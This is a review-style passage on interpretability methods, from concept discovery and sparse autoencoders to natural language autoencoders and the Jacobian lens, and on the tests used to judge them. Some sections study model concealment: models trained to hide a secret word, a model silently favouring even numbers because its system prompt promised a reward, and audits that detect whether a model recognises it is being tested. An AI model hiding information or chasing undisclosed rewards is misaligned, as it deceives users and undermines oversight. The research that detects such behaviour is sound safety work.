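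Suppose a layer has three channels and CRAFT finds the concepts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A picture with one unit of the first concept and two of the second would have the activations (2, 3, 6). Concepts can't cancel each other out because none of the numbers are negative, and this tends to make the concepts recognisable parts.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have become popular for language models. The idea behind them is that a network may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An SAE turns an activation x into a long list z that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds the activation as

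x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is the direction of one dictionary item and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so the SAE has to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping the entries of z small and few. Some versions simply fix how many entries may be active. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, had 73,728 items, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

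### Coherence and names

Ghorbani and colleagues had 30 people describe each of ACE's groups in one word. On average, 56% of them used a group's most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Someone who thinks the group means "person" would predict different behavior from the classifier when a person's face is hidden than someone who thinks it means "face".

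SAEs have too many items for people to label, so a language model usually labels them. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 passages that strongly activated an item and wrote a short description. A second copy of the model used the description to guess which of 100 other passages activated the item, and its accuracy was the item's interpretability score.

Colin and colleagues tested coherence directly with 481 people in three experiments. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated either a single neuron or a CRAFT concept, along with nine contrasting pictures, and then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. In a ResNet-50, they chose correctly 85.1% of the time for CRAFT concepts and 76.2% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. In an older network, VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%.

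The experiments behind these figures controlled for an easier way of solving the task. If the contrasting pictures all show monkeys, a participant can pick the picture without a monkey without noticing the pattern. The researchers therefore matched the two sets of pictures by category where they could, though they say this only partly solved the problem. They also checked that the CRAFT concepts influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

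This is good evidence that discovered concepts are more coherent than neurons, but weaker evidence about their names, because people can do the task without identifying the right pattern. If nine pictures all show furry ears, someone who thinks the pattern is "ears" and someone who thinks it is "fur" can both pick the right tenth picture.

### Comparing the explanation's sum with the model's output

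A concept can be coherent and matter to the model even when the explanation as a whole accounts for little of the output. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) measured how much of the output an explanation accounts for by asking whether the concepts shown to a user, together with their stated importance, are enough to work out the model's answer.

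The last step of an image classifier is a weighted sum. It multiplies the final activations by a set of weights for each class and adds up the results. Kumar and Ahuja compute an equally simple sum from the explanation:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖcᵢₖ

cᵢₖ is how strongly concept k of class i is present in the picture, and αᵢₖ is the concept's stated importance. If "wheel" has strength 2 and importance 3, and "window" has strength 1 and importance 1, the explanation predicts a class score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

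They then compare the predicted scores ŷ with the model's scores y, and the resulting probabilities p̂ with the model's probabilities p. For N pictures and C classes, the two errors are

score error = (1/NC) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

probability error = (1/2N) Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

with both sums running over all pictures and all classes. The probability error is 0 when the explanation reproduces the model's probabilities exactly and 1 when the two have nothing in common.

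The sum is deliberately simple because it represents the reasoning a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the model's answer. Earlier measures allowed much more complex calculations. One rebuilt the activations from the concepts and ran them through the model's own final layer. Another trained an extra network with about a million parameters to do the rebuilding. An explanation can score well on such measures even if no reader could work out the model's answer from it.

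Kumar and Ahuja tested all three measures on explanations of known quality: a perfect one made of the model's own final weights, one with random importance values, and one with random concept directions as well. On their measure, the score error rose from 0 to 2.70 and then 3.17, and the probability error from 0 to 0.862 and then 0.883. The measure that used the model's own final layer still gave a perfect result when only the importance values were random, because it does not use them. The measure with the extra network did worse. In one version, it matched the model's top answer 9.0% of the time for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the completely random one.

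They then tested seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into about a hundred object classes. The last row of the table shows the completely random explanation.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Score error | Probability error | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained to preserve accuracy | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
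| CRAFT | Matrix factorisation, repeated for sub-concepts | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | Matrix factorisation | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | A group of directions for each concept | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | As MCD, with a segmentation model | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | Learned dictionary | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Random | None | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

ICE's explanations lead to the model's top answer 98.9% of the time, yet their probability error is 0.628. Suppose, for example, that the model gives "dog" a probability of 98%, while the explanation implies 35% and spreads the rest thinly over the other classes. The top answer is "dog" either way, but the probability error is 0.63, so the explanation doesn't account for the model's high confidence.

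Matching the model's top answer is also too easy a test. In the check with random importance values, the explanation still matched it 97.5% of the time. A user who wants to know why the model said "dog" and not "wolf" needs an explanation that is roughly right about "wolf" too.

CRAFT's errors look no better than random, but they probably overstate how badly it does. Its importance values measure how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for. They aren't natural weights for a sum, so some of the error may come from a mismatch in units. Kumar and Ahuja also report a correlation that compares only the order of the classes, so the size of the scores doesn't affect it directly. It was 0.068 for CRAFT, 0.093 for ICE and 0.366 for the SAE, where 1 is perfect agreement. Units are therefore unlikely to be the whole problem, though the order of classes that the model considers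 very unlikely may not matter much to a user.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes. Most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from pictures of that class, so the concepts for "wolf" fit a picture of a dog badly. Most also aren't required to reproduce the model's scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the scores in full only by including a leftover term that nobody can interpret and the user never sees. Adding concepts helped MCD and HU-MCD up to a point, but hardly helped CRAFT or ICE.

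The SAE did best on this task but not on all of them. On a network that predicts facial attributes, MCD reproduced 96.6% of the answers and the SAE 81.9%. On a network that estimates age, the SAE's explanation differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

The benchmark covers only the final layer, where the model computes a weighted sum. Earlier layers affect the output in more complicated ways, so the same comparison would not work there. The benchmark tests directions and importance values but not the names given to them, so an explanation with zero error could still have a direction for fur labeled "ear". These failures therefore can't be due to human vocabulary.

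### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of regions it tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that methods for explaining AI models have a similar problem.

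In one experiment, a version of the language model BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier could recover some of this information. The network had learned nothing about reviews, but random weights still pass on a scrambled version of the input, just as an untrained AlexNet contains information about letters.

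SAEs can produce the same kind of result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated those features. For the larger models, labels from the random copies scored about as well as labels from the trained ones, although the random copies were very poor at predicting text.

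Most of those labels were probably correct. A random network still receives a consistent signal for each word, so an SAE can find an item that is active on one word, and a label naming that word will score well. When the researchers gave every word a new random signal each time it appeared, the scores fell nearly to chance. A good label is therefore not evidence that the model had learned the concept.

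The items also differed in a way the scores didn't capture. In the trained models, items in later layers were active on a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract features, while those in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in scores for the smallest models. Their results therefore don't show that SAEs find the same things in trained and random networks.

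Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, each item's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. This SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary one. Another test measured whether changing items could edit a fact, such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping its language French. The partly random SAE scored 0.73 on this test, and the ordinary one scored 0.72.

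The requirement that directions stay "close" to their starting points was fairly loose. The cosine similarity had to be at least 0.8, which still allows a direction to have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with completely fixed directions is a stricter comparison, and it did worse. It explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same type, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 for editing facts. Training the directions improves an SAE, but even SAEs with untrained directions score higher than most readers would expect. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

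They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth type recovered 43%. If real models are similar, an SAE could explain typical text well but miss most of the rare concepts.

Méloux and colleagues recommend also running every method on random copies of the network, and keeping a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. In their trial with simple classifiers, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call this test a very low bar. Passing it shows that training made a difference, but several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

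### Readable items that don't affect the output

An item in a trained model can also match a concept without affecting the model's output. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small language models on artificial languages with known rules, including a simple fragment of English. An SAE trained on the English model's activations had an item that was active only on adjectives.

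The researchers fixed this item at a series of values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, while the model wrote sentences. If the model used the item, the mix of adjectives, nouns and verbs should have changed. The mix stayed essentially the same, and so did the share of grammatical sentences.

Another model wrote arithmetic expressions in which the operator comes first, so it had to track how many more expressions it needed to finish. One SAE item was active exactly when one more was needed. The researchers gave the model unfinished sequences that needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and fixed the item at a high value, zero and a low value. The model completed every sequence correctly at all three values.

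An explanation that cited the adjective item as a cause of the model's choices would be wrong, even though "adjective" perfectly describes when the item is active. But the result doesn't show that the model ignores adjectives, because the same information may have reached the output through other items. Méloux and colleagues describe this kind of redundancy as a general difficulty. The models were also tiny, with two layers. In much larger models, some items affect the output as their labels predict, as in the experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California".

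Menon and colleagues responded by adding a term to the SAE's training objective that rewards items for affecting the model's output. In the same artificial languages, this often produced items that were both readable and influential.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The experiments so far concern the items an SAE finds. An SAE also leaves part of each activation unexplained, which is the difference between the original activation and the SAE's version, x − x̂. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

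Much of the remainder was surprisingly regular. A fixed linear formula applied to the original activation could predict about half of it, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Large and small SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same words. Some of the predictable part probably consists of features that a larger SAE would learn.

The rest behaved differently. In the middle layers that the researchers studied most closely, it stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active items was fixed. When they trained a new SAE on this part alone, its items were harder to interpret. Leaving this part out harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size.

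This persistent part could include noise, or information in a form that an SAE can't express as a sum of a few directions, so we can't conclude that it contains the model's inhuman concepts. The researchers reduced it by using the output of SAEs from earlier layers, which suggests that at least some of it is related to features that other SAEs had already captured.

How much SAEs leave unexplained depends heavily on the measure. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), SAEs explained 77.6% of the variation in one Llama model's activations and 86.8% in a Qwen model's. But replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions recovered 98.3% and 99.1% of the models' predictive performance, so what the SAEs left out had little effect on prediction.

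That measure has a baseline that is easy to beat. As Heap and colleagues describe it, it compares the SAE with replacing all of a layer's activations with zeros. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 2, and zeroing the layer raises it to 12. An SAE that recovers 98% of the difference still leaves an error of 2.2, which is 10% higher than the original. An average over ordinary text also gives little weight to rare situations, which may matter most to someone checking a model for deception.

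*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the percentage of variation explained can also mislead. In some language models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the activations. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets an excellent score even if it reproduces the rest poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33.0% of the variation outside that direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

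### Tying the concepts to the model's answers

Many of these methods aim to rebuild activations, and nothing in that aim favours the parts of an activation that determine the output. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) add such a requirement in *FACE*. Their method starts with the same matrix factorisation as CRAFT, but minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ·KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

where U and W play the roles of Z and D, and h is the rest of the classifier. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows as the probabilities from the rebuilt activations move away from the original ones. The number λ sets how much this matters compared with rebuilding the activations accurately.

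The requirement can change the explanation. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head and FACE's was the fur on the body. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT picked out hair, while FACE picked out facial features.

With MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, the KL divergence was 0.221 for FACE and 0.400 for CRAFT. With ResNet-34, the difference was small, 0.220 against 0.240. FACE also preserved the right answer more reliably. On pictures of trains that the original ResNet-34 had classified perfectly, accuracy stayed at 100% with FACE's version of the activations but fell to 40% with CRAFT's.

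These results don't settle whether the network relied on the rabbit's fur. FACE trains on the KL divergence, so a low value is partly expected. An average divergence of 0.22 also guarantees only that the average probability error is below about 0.33, by a standard inequality that Bhusal and colleagues cite. They feed the rebuilt activations through the original classifier, which is an easier test than the weighted sum that Kumar and Ahuja require. Their other main test deletes concepts from the activations in order of importance. FACE did better than CRAFT on it, but Kumar and Ahuja distrust such tests because deletion can produce activations unlike any the model normally processes. The experiments also changed the activations, not the fur in the picture. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people understand the new concepts.

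In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) build an image classifier whose answer depends only on the discovered concepts. The later layers receive the activations as reconstructed by an SAE inside the network, instead of the original activations, so whatever the SAE leaves out can't influence the answer.

The other layers are B-cos layers. Each one multiplies its input by a table of weights that depends on the picture, and adds no constants. The researchers can therefore multiply these tables together and write every class score as an exact sum of contributions from the concepts. In one picture of a school bus, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score. They can also divide each concept's activation exactly among the pixels. On ImageNet, the model lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with the same network without the SAE.

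### When only the name is human

FaCT's explanation accounts for all of FaCT's score, but not for the scores of other networks, including the original network before the researchers inserted the SAE. The heatmaps for the face classifier trained on filtered pictures were limited in the same way. People who want an explanation this exact have to use the new model.

Even when the contributions add up exactly to the score, removing a concept that contributed 4.3% of it may change the score by more or less than 4.3%, because the weights depend on the picture. A score can also be divided exactly in more than one way. If a score is 2 × 3 = 6, one could assign 3 to each factor, or all 6 to one of them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested their contributions separately, by deleting concepts in order of importance, and found that scores fell faster than with other ways of ranking them.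 In one layer, deleting just a few concepts caused a sharp drop in accuracy. Those concepts contributed to every decision the model made, so they can't explain much about why it chose one class over another.

How well the concepts are named is a separate question from how much they explain. In one example, the model mistook basketball for volleyball, and the researchers traced the mistake to four concepts that raised the scores for both sports, which they describe as a ball, jerseys, a person with a shirt, and limbs. They also tried an automatic tool that matches concepts to common English words, and chose the best of its top three suggestions for each concept. The words for the first two, "balls" and "jerseys", match the researchers' descriptions, but the person with a shirt became "rugby" and the limbs became "flexible".

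A concept's name changes what a reader expects but not the concept's contribution. Someone who reads "flexible" might expect the concept to be active for a gymnast or a rubber hose, while someone who reads "limbs" would expect it to be active for a person standing still. If the concept responded to large areas of bare skin, both readers would be wrong, and "limbs" would be an imposed category even though the explanation's arithmetic was correct.

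Even in the best case, where the concepts do produce the model's answer, the words used to describe them may be wrong. This is a much narrower problem, and a better word may be available. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found one concept that responded to ships' masts and another that responded to the blaze on a dog's face. A standard set of labelled object parts had no label for the mast and none precise enough for the blaze, although "mast" and "blaze" are ordinary English words.

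One could also leave out the names and show people only the pictures and the highlighted pixels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had 38 volunteers rate how interpretable such displays were, and highlighting raised the ratings for concepts in early layers by about half a point out of five. But people shown ACE's unlabelled groups readily supplied their own words, and they didn't all choose the same ones. The ratings measure whether people felt they could find a meaning. To test whether that meaning was right, the experimenters would have to change only the limbs in the picture, leaving the bare skin and everything else the same, and see whether the concept's activation changed.

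## Written descriptions of a language model's internal state

A language model can describe another model's activations in whole sentences rather than single words such as "limbs" or "flexible". Sentences can describe distinctions that no single word covers, but they also contain more claims that could be wrong.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, based on the passages that activated each neuron most. A model then used each description to predict the neuron's activity on other passages, and most of the predictions were poor.

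Two years later, in *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, rather than describe neurons one at a time. In one example, the other model had learned a game in which it had to help the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the goal and the secret word from that model's activations.

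It can be hard to tell whether a correct answer from an oracle reveals anything about how the model used the text it has just read. An activation carries a lot of information about that text, so the oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. Researchers call this text inversion.

The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One oracle, given activations from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers think their minimal training recipe made both problems worse.

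### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions and no known answers. It uses three copies of the language model under study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it as follows:

1. The first copy, which stays unchanged, reads some text. The researchers take its activation h from one layer, at one token (a word or piece of a word).
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes four or five short passages.
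3. The third copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, without h or the original text, and a learned formula turns its own activation into an estimate, ĥ.
4. The squared distance between h and ĥ is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

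The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5, and the reconstructor brings this down to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, for three Claude models, reached 0.6 to 0.8.

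Training works poorly without preparation, because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input and produces nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at a random point and list the features a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer first learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This step alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

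Claude wrote its summaries by guessing from the text what a language model would be "thinking", without access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions suggest answers to Claude and introduce unknown biases.

### Signs that the descriptions carry real information

As training continued, the descriptions for all three Claude models became more useful for predicting facts about the text and the model's behaviour, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all these tests, so the tests are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that an autoencoder is needed.

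Editing a description gives stronger evidence. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that one token. When the added difference was large enough, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

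The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When it did succeed, the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", because the edited description contained that word, whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then replaced the word "reward" in the written description of the model's internal state, so that even numbers earned a penalty, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activations had less effect. Because the edit replaced only that word, it couldn't have worked by promoting the answer directly. But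 the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

They also looked for a hidden code shared by the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning rather than the exact wording.

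Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence against text inversion. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which an author wrote a book, and the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. They worded the questions in 32 ways, and with almost every wording the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. If the descriptions were just garbled copies of the text, they should have been less helpful than the original.

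One possible objection is that the verbalizer, as a capable language model, might infer things that the activation doesn't encode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle.

Other researchers have used models trained to conceal a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve such models, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the autoencoders had been trained only on the original models. Since the models hint at the word as they write, a good guesser might get it from the text. Bazzani and Mossing avoid this by reading the activation just before the model's reply begins. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead described the difference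 between the concealing model's activations and the original model's. They recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Many of the claims in the descriptions are nevertheless false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims against the input text. About 64% of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or things and 24% of claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

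The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. They can check only claims about the text, so nobody knows whether this approach also works for claims about what the model was thinking, which matter most.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. One source passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of an activation from that passage correctly indicated that the topic was someone's real name, but it contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell"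 and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

These figures aren't error rates for claims about the model's computation, because a true statement about the model's expectations could have no support in the text. The descriptions were still informative. Given only the descriptions, another language model correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the source text and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

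Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar passages to check that the descriptions conveyed more than a general topic. If one passage is "Alice lent Bob a book" and the other is "Bob lent Alice a book", a description that mentions only the loan of a book doesn't show who lent it. The researchers compared how likely a judge was to answer correctly with the correct description and with the description of the other passage. At the start of reinforcement learning, the correct description made the right answer roughly two or three times as likely (a log ratio of about 0.6 to 1.1). This later rose to three to eleven times as likely (a log ratio of 1.2 to 2.4).

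### Good reconstruction from false statements

A description can be informative even when it is false, because reconstruction doesn't require it to be true. Suppose a verbalizer mentions King Jungjong whenever a text is about Korean royal history, whether or not the king appears in it. The reconstructor, which trains on the same descriptions, learns to turn "Jungjong" into an activation typical of Korean royal history. The FVE goes up even though most of the statements about the king are false, and the king is a proxy concept for anyone who takes those statements literally.

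An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's internal state almost as well when its descriptions are mostly false, as the earlier experiment on Qwen2.5-7B shows. Claude wrote deliberately false starting summaries for one version of the autoencoder. Before reinforcement learning, that version had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal version. Afterwards the figures were 0.68 and 0.70, even though nearly all the claims about the text from the version started on false summaries were still wrong.

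The normal version also did badly. Reinforcement learning raised its FVE but made its descriptions less accurate, and the share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Claude nearly always quoted the last token of the text correctly in the false summaries, even when it invented everything else, and this probably explains part of the result. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. One of the experimenters later trained a version to quote the preceding text instead of describing it. That version also reached 0.67, although its quotations were mostly invented passages similar in theme or style.

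Descriptions don't always repeat what Claude wrote at the start. In another version of the experiment, the experimenters added a sentence to every summary declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, since it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training can therefore remove material that is useless for reconstruction, but it provides little incentive to correct a false statement that helps the reconstructor.

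The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's configuration. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder was far more accurate, so these error rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. However, that autoencoder had a lower FVE, 0.61, than either Qwen version. A high FVE does not guarantee accurate descriptions, whatever the system.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also found a case where reconstruction depended on the wording of a false description. Researchers disagree about whether training usually makes the descriptions worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude autoencoders. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE. The two teams used different models and judges, and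 either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true ones, using Claude to check each description against the text and several continuations that the model might write. Applying this reward throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague. For example, a description that had named a university and its Korean language club became "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the reward only briefly at the end of training improved accuracy substantially with much less loss of detail, but the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

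Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They argue that the usual error can't reward some kinds of true information. The autoencoder scales every activation to length 1. For a given description, let μ be the average of all the activations that it could apply to. The smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is then

2 − 2‖μ‖

which depends only on that average. Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down, each equally often. The four directions average to zero, so the best possible error without a description is 2. Now suppose the description is "horizontal". It rules out two of the four possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit.

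In a version called Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" is enough to identify "right", and training rewards including it. The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method. "Unsupported" covers both claims that contradict the source text and claims with no support in it.

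| | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims and remained about as useful, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues caution that the better training signal doesn't guarantee that a description matches the model's computation.

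Even a perfectly accurate description of an activation might not explain the model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by giving Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. They then had another model try to determine this from a description of the activation at the square.

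Its performance improved during the first 100 training steps, but neither more training nor any of the researchers' changes to the method raised it further. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite a separate study in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

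This is a serious limitation for finding out what a model relies on. Anthropic uses these autoencoders in safety audits, partly to detect whether a model has recognised that it is in a test. Šekrst and Geld accept that Anthropic's checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use but, as they put it in their paper's title, identifying a state is not the same as explaining it.

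### The part of an activation that can surface as words

A different method from Anthropic looks for the words a model is ready to say, without having a second model write about them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The researchers calculate how a small change to an activation in one layer would alter the model's final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average the results over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J. The lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

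lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into scores for the next token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts identifies words that an activation tends to make the model output, even if the model isn't about to output them now.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens ranked "spider" highly, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that these models reason with some concepts that people have words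 for.

The researchers use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that the lens captures. To find it, they approximate the activation as a positively weighted sum of a few word directions, usually no more than 25. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are typically active above the level expected by chance. Together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

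The proportion is similar for single concepts. The researchers obtained a direction for each concept from the model's activation when someone asked about it. Only 6–7% of that direction's variance was in the J-space, but this small part had most of the effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped its choice for another. When they swapped only the J-space part of each concept, the new item appeared in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder, scaled to the same size.

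Some of this follows from how the lens works, since it selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The results for unspoken reasoning are less circular. The researchers built representations of intermediate concepts such as "China" without using the lens, then split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainders. When the researchers also stopped the remainders from reintroducing the concept into the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%.

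A word can also appear in the lens without affecting what the model does. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in both kinds of task. An explanation claiming that the model relied on this representation of the language would therefore be right about the first two answers but wrong about the continuation.

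The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. It can break lines of text at roughly the right width while the lens shows no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties doesn't change where it breaks them. When someone asks how long a line is, numbers appear, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. The information about line length was available both times, but it was in a reportable form only when someone asked about it.

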